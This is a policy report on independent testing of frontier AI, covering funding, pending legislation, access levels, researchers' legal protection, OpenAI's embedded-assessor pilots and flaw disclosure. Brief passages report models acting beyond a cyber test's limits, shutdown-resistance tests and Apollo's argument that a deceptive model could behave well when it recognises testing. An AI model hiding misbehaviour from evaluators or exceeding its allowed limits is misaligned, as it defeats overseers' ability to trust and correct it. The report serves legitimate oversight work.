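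Security is a reason to control how outsiders work, but it does not require keeping them out. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the US Congress whose text was published by Rep. Trahan's office, would give auditors access to unredacted material but let the developer restrict note-taking and copying, or require auditors to read the material on its premises. It would also let the developer redact what it publishes, provided that it justifies the redactions and keeps the removed information for at least five years. Many useful tests involve no secrets. For example, testers can find out whether a chatbot gives a child dangerous diet advice without access to Anthropic's or OpenAI's internal data.

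AI companies set release dates that leave outsiders little time to test. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

AI companies should run automatic checks on every version of a model and test early models that are too sensitive to share. But they should not be the only ones deciding what to look for, since a serious finding can delay a product they want to sell. Contracted evaluators suit specialised questions that need confidential access, such as a model's abilities in biology. Government institutes should run the tests that involve weapons or classified knowledge.

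Non-profits are well placed to test public products for harms that companies have little commercial reason to investigate, and to publish quickly. They can also investigate incidents if the company gives them the records. Academic labs should design the tests, check the judge models and run multi-year studies. A non-profit that finds a possible harm in a week could ask a lab to measure how common it is, and a company could then run the lab's test regularly.

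### A small sector with one large fundraiser

Outside testers can do their share of this work only if they have enough people and money. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. CNBC compared this with the $13.6 million in contributions that METR reported for 2024. The increase is large, but the figures aren't directly comparable because donors may pay a commitment over several years. METR estimated in its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) that each of its three main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or about $15 million in total. The new commitments are more than four times that amount.

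Staff numbers have grown more slowly. METR had 20 employees when TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* profiled it in 2024, and fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, estimated that the field had a few dozen organisations worldwide.

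The leading developers, by contrast, have raised tens of billions of dollars and employ thousands of people. The FRONTIER Act's top tier would cover companies that spent at least $10 billion on AI-related development over three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. METR's $71 million is about 0.7% of that minimum.

The gap in computing may be even harder to close. Mother Jones reports that many OpenAI employees use AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks, lists on its *Funders* page a $600,000 grant for computing that it received in July 2026. At $20,000 a day, one OpenAI employee would use up the grant in 30 days.

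More money will not immediately produce more testers. METR's funding commitments exceed $1.4 million per current employee, so it may now have more trouble finding skilled people than donors. Robin Bloomfield, who helped found the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. The money is also going to a narrow range of subjects. METR plans to spend its new funds on autonomous capabilities, self-improving AI, monitoring, risk assessments and incident investigations. These are reasonable priorities, but they leave few established groups for a funder who wants to support testing for emotional dependence or sexual images.

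### Ways of paying, and the conflicts they create

**Company fees** are the simplest arrangement. The developer hires the tester, who then has a reason to please the developer to get more work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report might worry: "Is my business going to dry up?" In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would pay for embedded assessors from Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies, so a harsh assessment could put more than one contract at risk. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and said the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources".

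A tester can depend on a company without taking a fee. METR accepts no money from AI companies, but it lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as having provided access and tokens (credit for using their models). METR says this access and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Personal ties add to the pressure. METR works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. One co-author of its November report on Anthropic received a job offer from the company during the project and declined it. METR's updated policy would require someone in that position to withdraw from the work. Disclosing such ties helps readers judge a report, but METR would still need the company's permission for another project.

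**Philanthropy** can fund testing without money from the company being tested. METR refuses company money and also turns down donations from employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. However, donors gain influence over which harms get tested, especially when one donor provides much of the money. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, gave Epoch AI over $26 million in 2026 alone. An organisation in that position could find it hard to pursue a question its main donor thought unimportant, even if the donor never interfered with a result. Donors can reduce the problem by giving general support for several years instead of paying for particular findings.

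**Government grants and contracts** can pay for tests of harms that matter to the public but not to a wealthy donor. METR, for example, earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office to advise on the risk of losing control of AI systems. But a government that wants its AI industry to grow may dislike findings that slow it down. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Donald Trump regards the industry as an engine for the American stock market and has encouraged "self-policing". Public funding for testing would be less open to political pressure if an independent board awarded it and the grant guaranteed the right to publish.

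**A levy** would collect money from all large developers and let a separate body choose the testers. A levy of 0.1% on $10 billion of spending would raise $10 million from one company, not far below the total contributions METR received in 2024. The main advantage is that a tester could criticise a company without losing that company's fee. The companies could still try to influence the body that spends the money, and the body might become reluctant to support anything that would reduce its income. The FRONTIER Act includes a small, similar fee on large developers, but it would cover the cost of registering them, not testing. The AI Safety Fund also pools money, but its contributors give voluntarily and can stop.

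**Mandatory audits** would guarantee demand for outside assessors. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants audits for every frontier developer, and its US policy director, Nat Purser, argues that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful. But a developer usually still chooses and pays its auditor. Freedman told CNBC that, without government oversight, assessors who depend on the labs for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". The FRONTIER Act would ban payment that depends on the result and bar developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other. It is unclear whether a sales partnership like Accenture's would count as a financial interest. A developer could also follow both rules and still switch to a more lenient auditor the next year.

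Fathom, which helped draft the bill, argues for several competing assessors, whose licences the government could revoke if their work failed in practice. Competition might improve their methods, but it could equally reward the most lenient assessors. The result would depend on whether the government was willing to revoke licences.

Philanthropic or public money with a guaranteed right to publish looks like the best initial funding for a new programme that wants to test public products. The programme should also pay for its own use of the models where it can. This costs more than accepting free credit from an AI company, but it means the company has no credit to withdraw. A levy would suit a larger permanent programme better, because the funding would not depend on one donor's continued interest.

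### What governments required by December 2026

NPR reported in the autumn of 2026 that no law yet required developers to use outside evaluators or specified how extensive an evaluation must be. It said the European Union's AI Act recommended outside evaluators for large developers but did not require them. Signing the code of practice that accompanies the Act is also voluntary.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026, with the support of Anthropic and OpenAI. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which would check AI companies against safety criteria. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors. Illinois' frontier-model safety law, SB 315, provides for audits from 2028. Congress may decide how much of these laws survives, because the FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on developers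 in third-party auditing, risk transparency and incident reporting.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page shows that it was referred to committee the same day. The bill would require two levels of outside checking. A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending, would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own published safety framework. A company with undemanding rules could therefore pass. A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether its precautions were adequate. If that organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would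 have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. Each violation could cost a developer up to $1 million a day. The Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, would report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the industry.

In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would keep state laws that protect people more and override only weaker ones. A week later there was no new bill text (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). By 1 December Trahan was considering going ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy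 Roundup*, 2026). If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. On 4 December AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law, although continuous independent evaluation was among the leading proposals.

Until then, the main national commitment in the United States is the White House accord of 29 September 2026. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page document, which includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Trump called it "morally binding", but it was still voluntary in December.

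Even if the FRONTIER Act succeeded, much of the testing in this field would remain unfunded. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident that involves weapons, certain crimes by an AI system acting without meaningful human oversight, or a loss of control. A chatbot that worsened eating disorders in thousands of separate users would fall outside that definition, so someone else would have to pay to test for it.

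## Getting access, legal protection and the right to publish

A group with the money to test an AI system still needs access to it and the right to publish its findings. How much access the group should ask for depends on the question it wants to answer.

### What each level of access can answer

Testing **the public product** is the best way to find out what happens to ordinary users, because testers meet the same filters and hidden instructions. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that safeguards can hide what the model could do without them, and that limits on use may stop testers from collecting enough replies to measure reliably how often a behaviour occurs.

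**An API** suits tests that need thousands of prompts, such as measuring how often a failure happens or comparing versions. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each word. Testers can use them to measure how likely a reply is even when it is too rare to turn up in a small sample. Charnock and colleagues class access to log-probabilities as grey-box, which gives testers more than black-box access (only sending prompts and reading replies) but less than white-box access (examining and retraining the whole model).

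**A model with its safeguards removed** shows the worst someone could do with it if every filter failed. Testers who also have the protected version can estimate how much the safeguards achieve. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied both versions, along with the model's raw written reasoning. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its post. Testing at this level can also be dangerous. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside partners in cyber evaluations had found incidents in which models acted beyond the test's intended limits. Some such evaluations use lowered safeguards. A small group without isolated computers and constant monitoring should probably not ask for a model with its safeguards removed.

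**Internal checkpoints and logs** help testers work out when a behaviour appeared and what caused it. Checkpoints are copies of a model that the developer saves during training. In TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of Palisade Research says that if a model does well on a test of whether it resists shutdown, only someone who can see records such as the training data can tell whether the developer trained it to pass that test. Logs of everyday use inside the company are also valuable. Apollo Research argues that a deceptive model that recognises a test could behave well until release, so evaluators need deeper access than prompts and replies. Apollo's own test of GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning often mentioned testing, gives reason to take this argument seriously.

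Access to **staff and code** lets a tester check whether a company does what its documents claim. The tester can read the code to see which agents a monitoring system covers, and ask an engineer why a warning went unanswered. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says employees "help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

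Charnock and colleagues propose three standard levels, each combining access to the model with information about it. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which might suit a minor update. AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a model much more capable than the last. AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for cases where the decision to release depends on the result. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice. The researchers match their levels to three phrases in the code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative". This is their own interpretation, so a company could sign the code and still disagree with it.

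Deeper access creates security risks for the company. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size, and an evaluator who works with several developers could accidentally carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods already used in other industries, including temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and staff screening. Evaluators also have secrets to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the example of test questions withheld from developers. If a company logged those questions and trained its next model on them, a higher score would be weak evidence that the model had improved.

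Testers don't need permission to examine openly published models, because anyone can download them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its assessments of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek as done without the company's involvement. However, results from an open model may not apply to ChatGPT or Claude.

Groups can test for most harms to ordinary users through the public product and the API. A group that asks for model checkpoints when it only needs 3,000 conversations will spend months negotiating and may have to sign away some of its right to publish.

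### Terms of service and the safe-harbour proposal

Testing a public product needs no contract, but it can break the terms that every user accepts. In a 2024 post for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and seven colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney often prohibited research into ways around safeguards. A company could suspend a researcher's account or even sue. Companies often gave little information about how they enforced these terms, and offered no formal way to appeal.

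AI companies' usage rules are meant to stop criminals, but a tester who poses as a fraudster sends much the same messages as a real one and may be suspended for it. Many researchers need the same account for other work, so a suspension can disrupt more than the one study. A cautious university might therefore drop a study that no company would have challenged.

Longpre and his colleagues asked companies to promise a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith research in the public interest from lawsuits, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect the researchers' accounts from suspension. Both would cover any flaw in the system, including harmful text and images, whereas existing protections mostly covered traditional security faults such as account break-ins. In return, researchers would have to obey the law, follow the company's policy for reporting flaws, protect people's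 privacy, and avoid harming users or disrupting the service.

Under the proposal, researchers would have to justify their actions afterwards, so attackers could not gain protection just by claiming to be researchers acting in good faith. Anyone who had stolen data or failed to report a flaw would lose the protection. Deciding who should judge good faith is harder. The Knight First Amendment Institute post quotes policies from Meta and Anthropic in which each company reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so a researcher who had just embarrassed the company could not rely on being protected.

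Protecting researchers' accounts is harder than promising not to sue them, because suspensions often happen before anyone has looked at the case. Longpre and his colleagues suggest that companies, with help from independent third parties, review researchers in advance or, at a minimum, review suspensions that seem unfair. A quick appeal to someone outside the company looks like the better minimum, because with advance review the company learns about the test before it happens.

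Even a generous safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. It also cannot override criminal law, which matters most in tests for sexual images of children.

### The copyright petition and the companies' promises

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Researchers worried that the ban might also cover bypassing AI safeguards. Security research already had an exemption, and a petition asked the US Copyright Office for a similar one for research on bias in AI.

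The petition failed in October 2024, when the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, followed the Copyright Office's advice to reject the exemption. The office reasoned that the obstacles came mainly from the companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. If so, a company's promise not to suspend accounts would help testers more than a change in copyright law. The office considers new exemptions every three years, so supporters can try again in 2027.

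A second US law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers unauthorised access to computers, and companies have used it against security researchers. When OpenAI tried to have The New York Times' copyright lawsuit dismissed, it alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

Two companies had gone further than the others by the time the 2024 proposal appeared. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Cohere allowed "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks" if researchers reported what they found, but it made no explicit legal promise. The scope of both policies was unclear. A non-profit studying emotional dependence, for instance, might not count as "academic" or be looking for a "vulnerability". Companies revise such policies often, so a group should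 keep a dated copy of the one in force when it tests.

### Researcher access programmes

Some companies run programmes that give approved researchers access to their models. A small university lab may need free credit to run a study, and approval makes account suspension less likely. But Longpre and his colleagues called the programmes unresponsive, and in a 2026 study, some companies did not answer requests for permission to test.

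The programmes also let the company decide which research goes ahead. It can favour projects that help its engineers and delay research critical of the company until the model is out of date. Longpre and his colleagues want larger programmes with impartial review of applications. Until those exist, a programme suits technical work on how models fail, where the company and the researcher want much the same thing. A group that plans to compare products or expose a harm should pay for ordinary access.

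### OpenAI's embedded pilots as a contract

Embedded assessors get much deeper access than any of these programmes offer, but the company has to accept the terms. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the announcement.

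| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can use | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Relevant code, data and training records, with some unreleased models and checkpoints | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task) | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts | One report, subject to redaction, with nothing on internal-only models |
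| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, samples of the model's behaviour and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential material |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's models and systems, through Goodfire's own software | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

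Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December, with a fuller assessment to follow in early 2027. By contrast, outside investigators had only six days on site after the Hugging Face attack in July, Mother Jones reports, and had so much material to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

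**The scope** of OpenAI's outside assessments is narrow. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run, and OpenAI acknowledged that this was "less expansive" than METR's proposal. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), the scope of a second METR assessment, on OpenAI's monitoring, was still under discussion. A narrow scope is reasonable in a pilot, and a clear question is easier to answer well. But a company could later cite a good result on one training run as if it covered everything else.

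**The limits on employee interviews** are the weakest part of the terms. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with information that embarrasses OpenAI is unlikely to share it under those conditions. Boise State Public Radio quotes Von Arx as saying that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

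OpenAI can redact confidential information from Apollo's reports, including evidence for the conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. It can also refuse access to data on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Those grounds are broad, and outsiders will have trouble telling whether OpenAI has applied them fairly.

The worst of Transluce's terms is the ban on publishing anything about internal-only models. Transluce will test at least one such model but cannot mention it in the public report, even if the model turns out to be deceptive. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it belongs to the organisation under assessment.

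**The right to disclose limits** is the strongest part. Transluce will publish which access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo can explain how redactions weaken its evidence. METR and Redwood Research had no such right during their three-week pilot at OpenAI that summer. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, so readers of the summary could not tell how much was missing.

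Goodfire's arrangement is useful but of a different kind, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thinks it looks like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but a company that OpenAI might buy is an odd choice to assess OpenAI.

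The Apollo and Transluce agreements are worth having, mostly because readers will learn what the assessors could not see. They would be much better if any employee could contact an assessor in confidence. A group that negotiates its own contract should give up almost any other term before the right to disclose the limits on its access. Without that disclosure, readers can mistake a report on a small part of a company for a report on the whole company.

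### What the companies had pledged

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable. Employees can read internal messages and do not need permission to talk to most of their colleagues. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI instead presented the pilots as support for its commitments under the White House accord. The accord's pledge to work with an external auditor or evaluator is far easier to meet than a promise of employee-like access.

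OpenAI told critics that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time and share what it learns. It also says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not yet on the approved list and request official statements about things they hear informally.

The reply is partly fair, since Anthropic has also acknowledged that standards for evaluators' access and reporting remain unsettled. But OpenAI did not need an industry standard to let assessors read Slack, and there was already plenty to build on. Transluce will use the AEF-1 standard to document its working conditions. In May OpenAI had published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), although it deals more with designing evaluations than with working inside a company. METR had also described the access it thought an alignment assessment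 needed.

Anthropic made its pledge first. It promised that evaluators could observe training, speak to staff and examine how it builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. After choosing Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, it agreed in October to give METR staff "employee-like access", including office space, hardware and internal tools. Anthropic told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the design of its models, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times.

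On paper, Anthropic's terms are closer to the pledge. Its employees may talk unless a subject is excluded, while OpenAI's may talk only if the company has approved them. But Anthropic's redactions to METR's November report showed that access does not guarantee publication. Team size also matters. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners. Six people can still investigate one question properly, so METR would do better to choose a few subjects than try to review everything.

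### The dispute over the dismissed researchers

Rules about who may speak to assessors became more contentious after OpenAI fired three safety researchers at the start of October. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that the one reason OpenAI gave him was the way he had communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job". Mikita Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI gave Jasmine Wang a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, that she had asked it to remove the access, and that she told the executive within minutes of opening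 a sensitive message by mistake.

The three researchers also believe OpenAI fired them for their views. They had warned colleagues that new model designs could make AI reasoning harder to monitor. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, they urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside assessors. The letter also said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

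OpenAI maintains that the three researchers broke its rules on sensitive information. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces the company's statement, in which OpenAI describes a breach of trust beyond what the letter covered and says it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. According to the Hindustan Times report, OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, and its security officers looked at their phones and saw that some had used disappearing messages with that person on Signal.

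Outsiders cannot settle this from the public evidence. Disappearing messages would be consistent with a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. OpenAI has not said what information was shared, and it may have good reason, since the details could be the secret it wants to protect. Both sides also have an interest in having their own version believed.

An outside group can still reduce the risk to the people it works with. Its contract should say which employees may talk to it, through which channels and about which subjects, and should protect anyone who follows those rules. Without written rules, employees have to guess what they may say, and it is safest for them to say nothing. Anthropic's list of excluded subjects is a reasonable model for setting limits on what employees may discuss.

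### Reporting a flaw and checking the repair

Most outside testers will never work inside a company, so when they find a fault in a public product, they will have to persuade someone else to fix it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper by Longpre and colleagues, calls for standard flaw reports, company programmes that accept reports of more than security flaws, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected.

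Suppose a charity finds that a chatbot gives dangerous diet advice to children. A usable report would name the product, version, date and account type, and attach the full conversations. It would state that testers posing as a 13-year-old received dangerous advice in six of 40 conversations. It would also explain who graded the replies, how they defined dangerous advice and why the advice could hurt a child. An engineer could then reproduce the fault and judge how urgent it is.

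Testers should also report faults that look minor. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and at first thought attackers could not use them. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the centre later combined them with another kind of attack and succeeded about half the time.

In coordinated disclosure, a practice from computer security, the finder of a fault first reports it privately to the company. The company confirms the fault, and the two sides agree on a publication date. The company uses the time to prepare a fix, but the finder publishes on that date even if the fix is late. Without a deadline, a company could delay publication indefinitely. The researchers who extracted ChatGPT's training data, for example, waited 90 days before publishing.

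A long delay makes most sense when publication would help attackers. There is less reason to delay for dangerous diet advice, because parents can act on a warning and attackers would have little to copy. The charity could warn the public within days and keep the exact prompts private until the company has had time to respond.

The same fault often affects several companies' products. Many of the attacks that worked against Claude Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's second competition also worked on other models. Models can share weaknesses because developers train them on similar text with similar methods. Many smaller products also run on a large developer's model and may inherit its faults. A charity that finds dangerous advice in one chatbot should therefore try the same conversations on its main rivals and on apps built on the same model. It should report to all the affected companies before it publishes,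 because telling only the first company could leave the others' users exposed when the fault becomes public.

The testers' last step is to check that the developer has fixed the vulnerabilities they found, so their contract should include the right to return and test again. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the vulnerabilities they found in its production safeguards, but CNA reports that the two groups had not verified this.

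The number of new tests needed depends on how often the fault appeared before. The charity saw dangerous advice in 15% of its 40 conversations. If nothing had changed, 19 safe conversations in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. But a sample of 40 gives only a rough estimate, and the true rate could have been as low as 6%, in which case the charity would need 49 safe conversations in a row. It should also vary the wording, since a company can block the exact phrases in a report without fixing the underlying fault. And it should ask some ordinary questions about food, because refusing to discuss meals with any teenager would be a new fault.

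## Finding harms that testing has missed

A charity that works on eating disorders already knows which harm it wants to test, but a funder starting a new programme first has to find out which harms nobody has tested well. The simplest way is to compare a list of harms with published tests and look for gaps.

### Mapping what people have tested

One of the largest published lists of harms is a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that collects risks from existing reports and papers. Its fourth version contains more than 1,700 entries, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). That is too many for anyone to check, but the database also groups them into broader subdomains, of which there were 23 at its launch. Kobie reported in *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* that even the fullest risk document covered only 70% of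 these subdomains. A group that starts from one company's list will probably miss something.

The next step is to divide each harm by language, user group and setting. The setting is the way people use the system, such as a single question, a long conversation, a voice call or an agent with access to someone's email. With 23 harms, ten languages, five user groups and four settings, there are 4,600 combinations. It makes sense to begin with those that involve many people, or in which users are especially vulnerable.

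The group then searches system cards, benchmarks, academic papers and reports by non-profits. An appendix to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* sorts past manual exercises by the testers' expertise and number, which helps with finding tests that lists of benchmarks leave out. A cell counts as filled only if a test covered that combination and somebody published the result. Part of a finished grid might look like this (the entries are invented):

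| Harm | Adults, English, single question | Teenagers, English, long conversation | Teenagers, Spanish, voice call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous diet advice | Results published | Test mentioned, no results | Nothing found |
| Help with a scam | Results published | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| Leaking personal details | Results published, for a 2023 model | Nothing found | Nothing found |

A harm may have been tested even if its cell is empty, because companies run many tests that they do not publish. CSET (2025), reporting on a workshop on AI testing, accepts that they have understandable reasons, including security and trade secrets. Before a group spends money on an empty cell, it should ask the developer and the main outside evaluators whether they have already run the test. If a company has tested for the harm and fixed what it found, a new test is less likely to find anything.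 But an independent test may still be worth running, because the public has no evidence either way.

An empty cell can also result from a narrow search. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the abilities and tendencies listed in the EU's code of practice for AI developers. The team used an AI model to sort the questions, after checking the method against 597 that people had labelled. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions dealt with made-up facts and 31.2% with unreliable performance. None dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research. But the questions came from only six benchmarks, mostly tests of general knowledge and reasoning. METR and Apollo Research, among others, run specialised tests for some of the missing subjects. So although the result is good evidence that a company can't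 meet the code with general benchmarks alone, it gives little reason to think that nobody tests for loss of control.

Cells that already contain tests need checking too. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) rates how well benchmarks cover ten kinds of risk from agents, giving "high" to unsafe tool use and "moderate" to indirect prompt injection. It also describes how benchmarks reach contradictory conclusions because they measure safety differently. Two tests in the same cell may therefore give different answers about which model is safer. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 72 specified the risks they did not cover. For the rest, whoever builds the grid has to read the prompts to find out what is missing.

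A grid can show gaps only among the harms already on its list. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, notes that researchers often derive such lists from theory or regulation, so the lists may miss ways that products fail in real use. Databases of reported incidents can supply some of the missing harms. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker, for example, classifies incidents by type of harm, severity and the people affected. A group should also set aside some of its budget for testing without a fixed target. Of the 210 benchmarks in the review by Yu and colleagues, 170 used prepared prompts to test only for known problems, and just two tested for unanticipated behaviour.

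### What developers report and what outsiders test

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) did a large study of this kind for social harms in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*. They examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model, and 248 later sources, such as academic papers and public leaderboards. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 came entirely from developers, and 20 contained developers' results for both their own models and other people's. The researchers also interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers.

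They scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven dimensions. A report got 0 if it did not mention an evaluation, 1 for a vague statement such as "we check for bias", 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 if it gave enough detail for readers to understand the test properly. For energy and money, naming the hardware was enough to get 1, because readers could make an estimate from it.

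| Dimension | Release reports that scored above 0 (of 186) | Scored third-party results |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 61 | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 93 | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 65 | 386 |
| Energy use and emissions | 77 | 154 |
| Privacy | 32 | 162 |
| Financial costs | 86 | 164 |
| Working conditions of data workers and moderators | 15 | 0 |

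Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. Third parties seem to report more thoroughly, but the averages exaggerate the difference. A developer that did not mention a dimension got 0 for it, and 873 of the 1,302 scores for release reports were zeros. Release reports averaged about 1.7 on the dimensions they did address. A third party that tested only for bias, however, does not seem to have lost points for ignoring energy use. The academic papers also had to be peer-reviewed to enter the study, and reviewers usually expect authors to explain their methods. On the other hand, the 0.77 appears to include reports that developers published after release, and release reports from industry alone averaged 0.56.

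Reporting has also declined. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Reuel and colleagues found similar trends at Google and Anthropic. The average score for energy and emissions in release reports fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. The average for bias fell from 1.5 to 0.32 by the second quarter of 2025, but rose to 1.09 in the next quarter. Some quarters include very few models (four in the third quarter of 2022), so one detailed report can change the average a lot.

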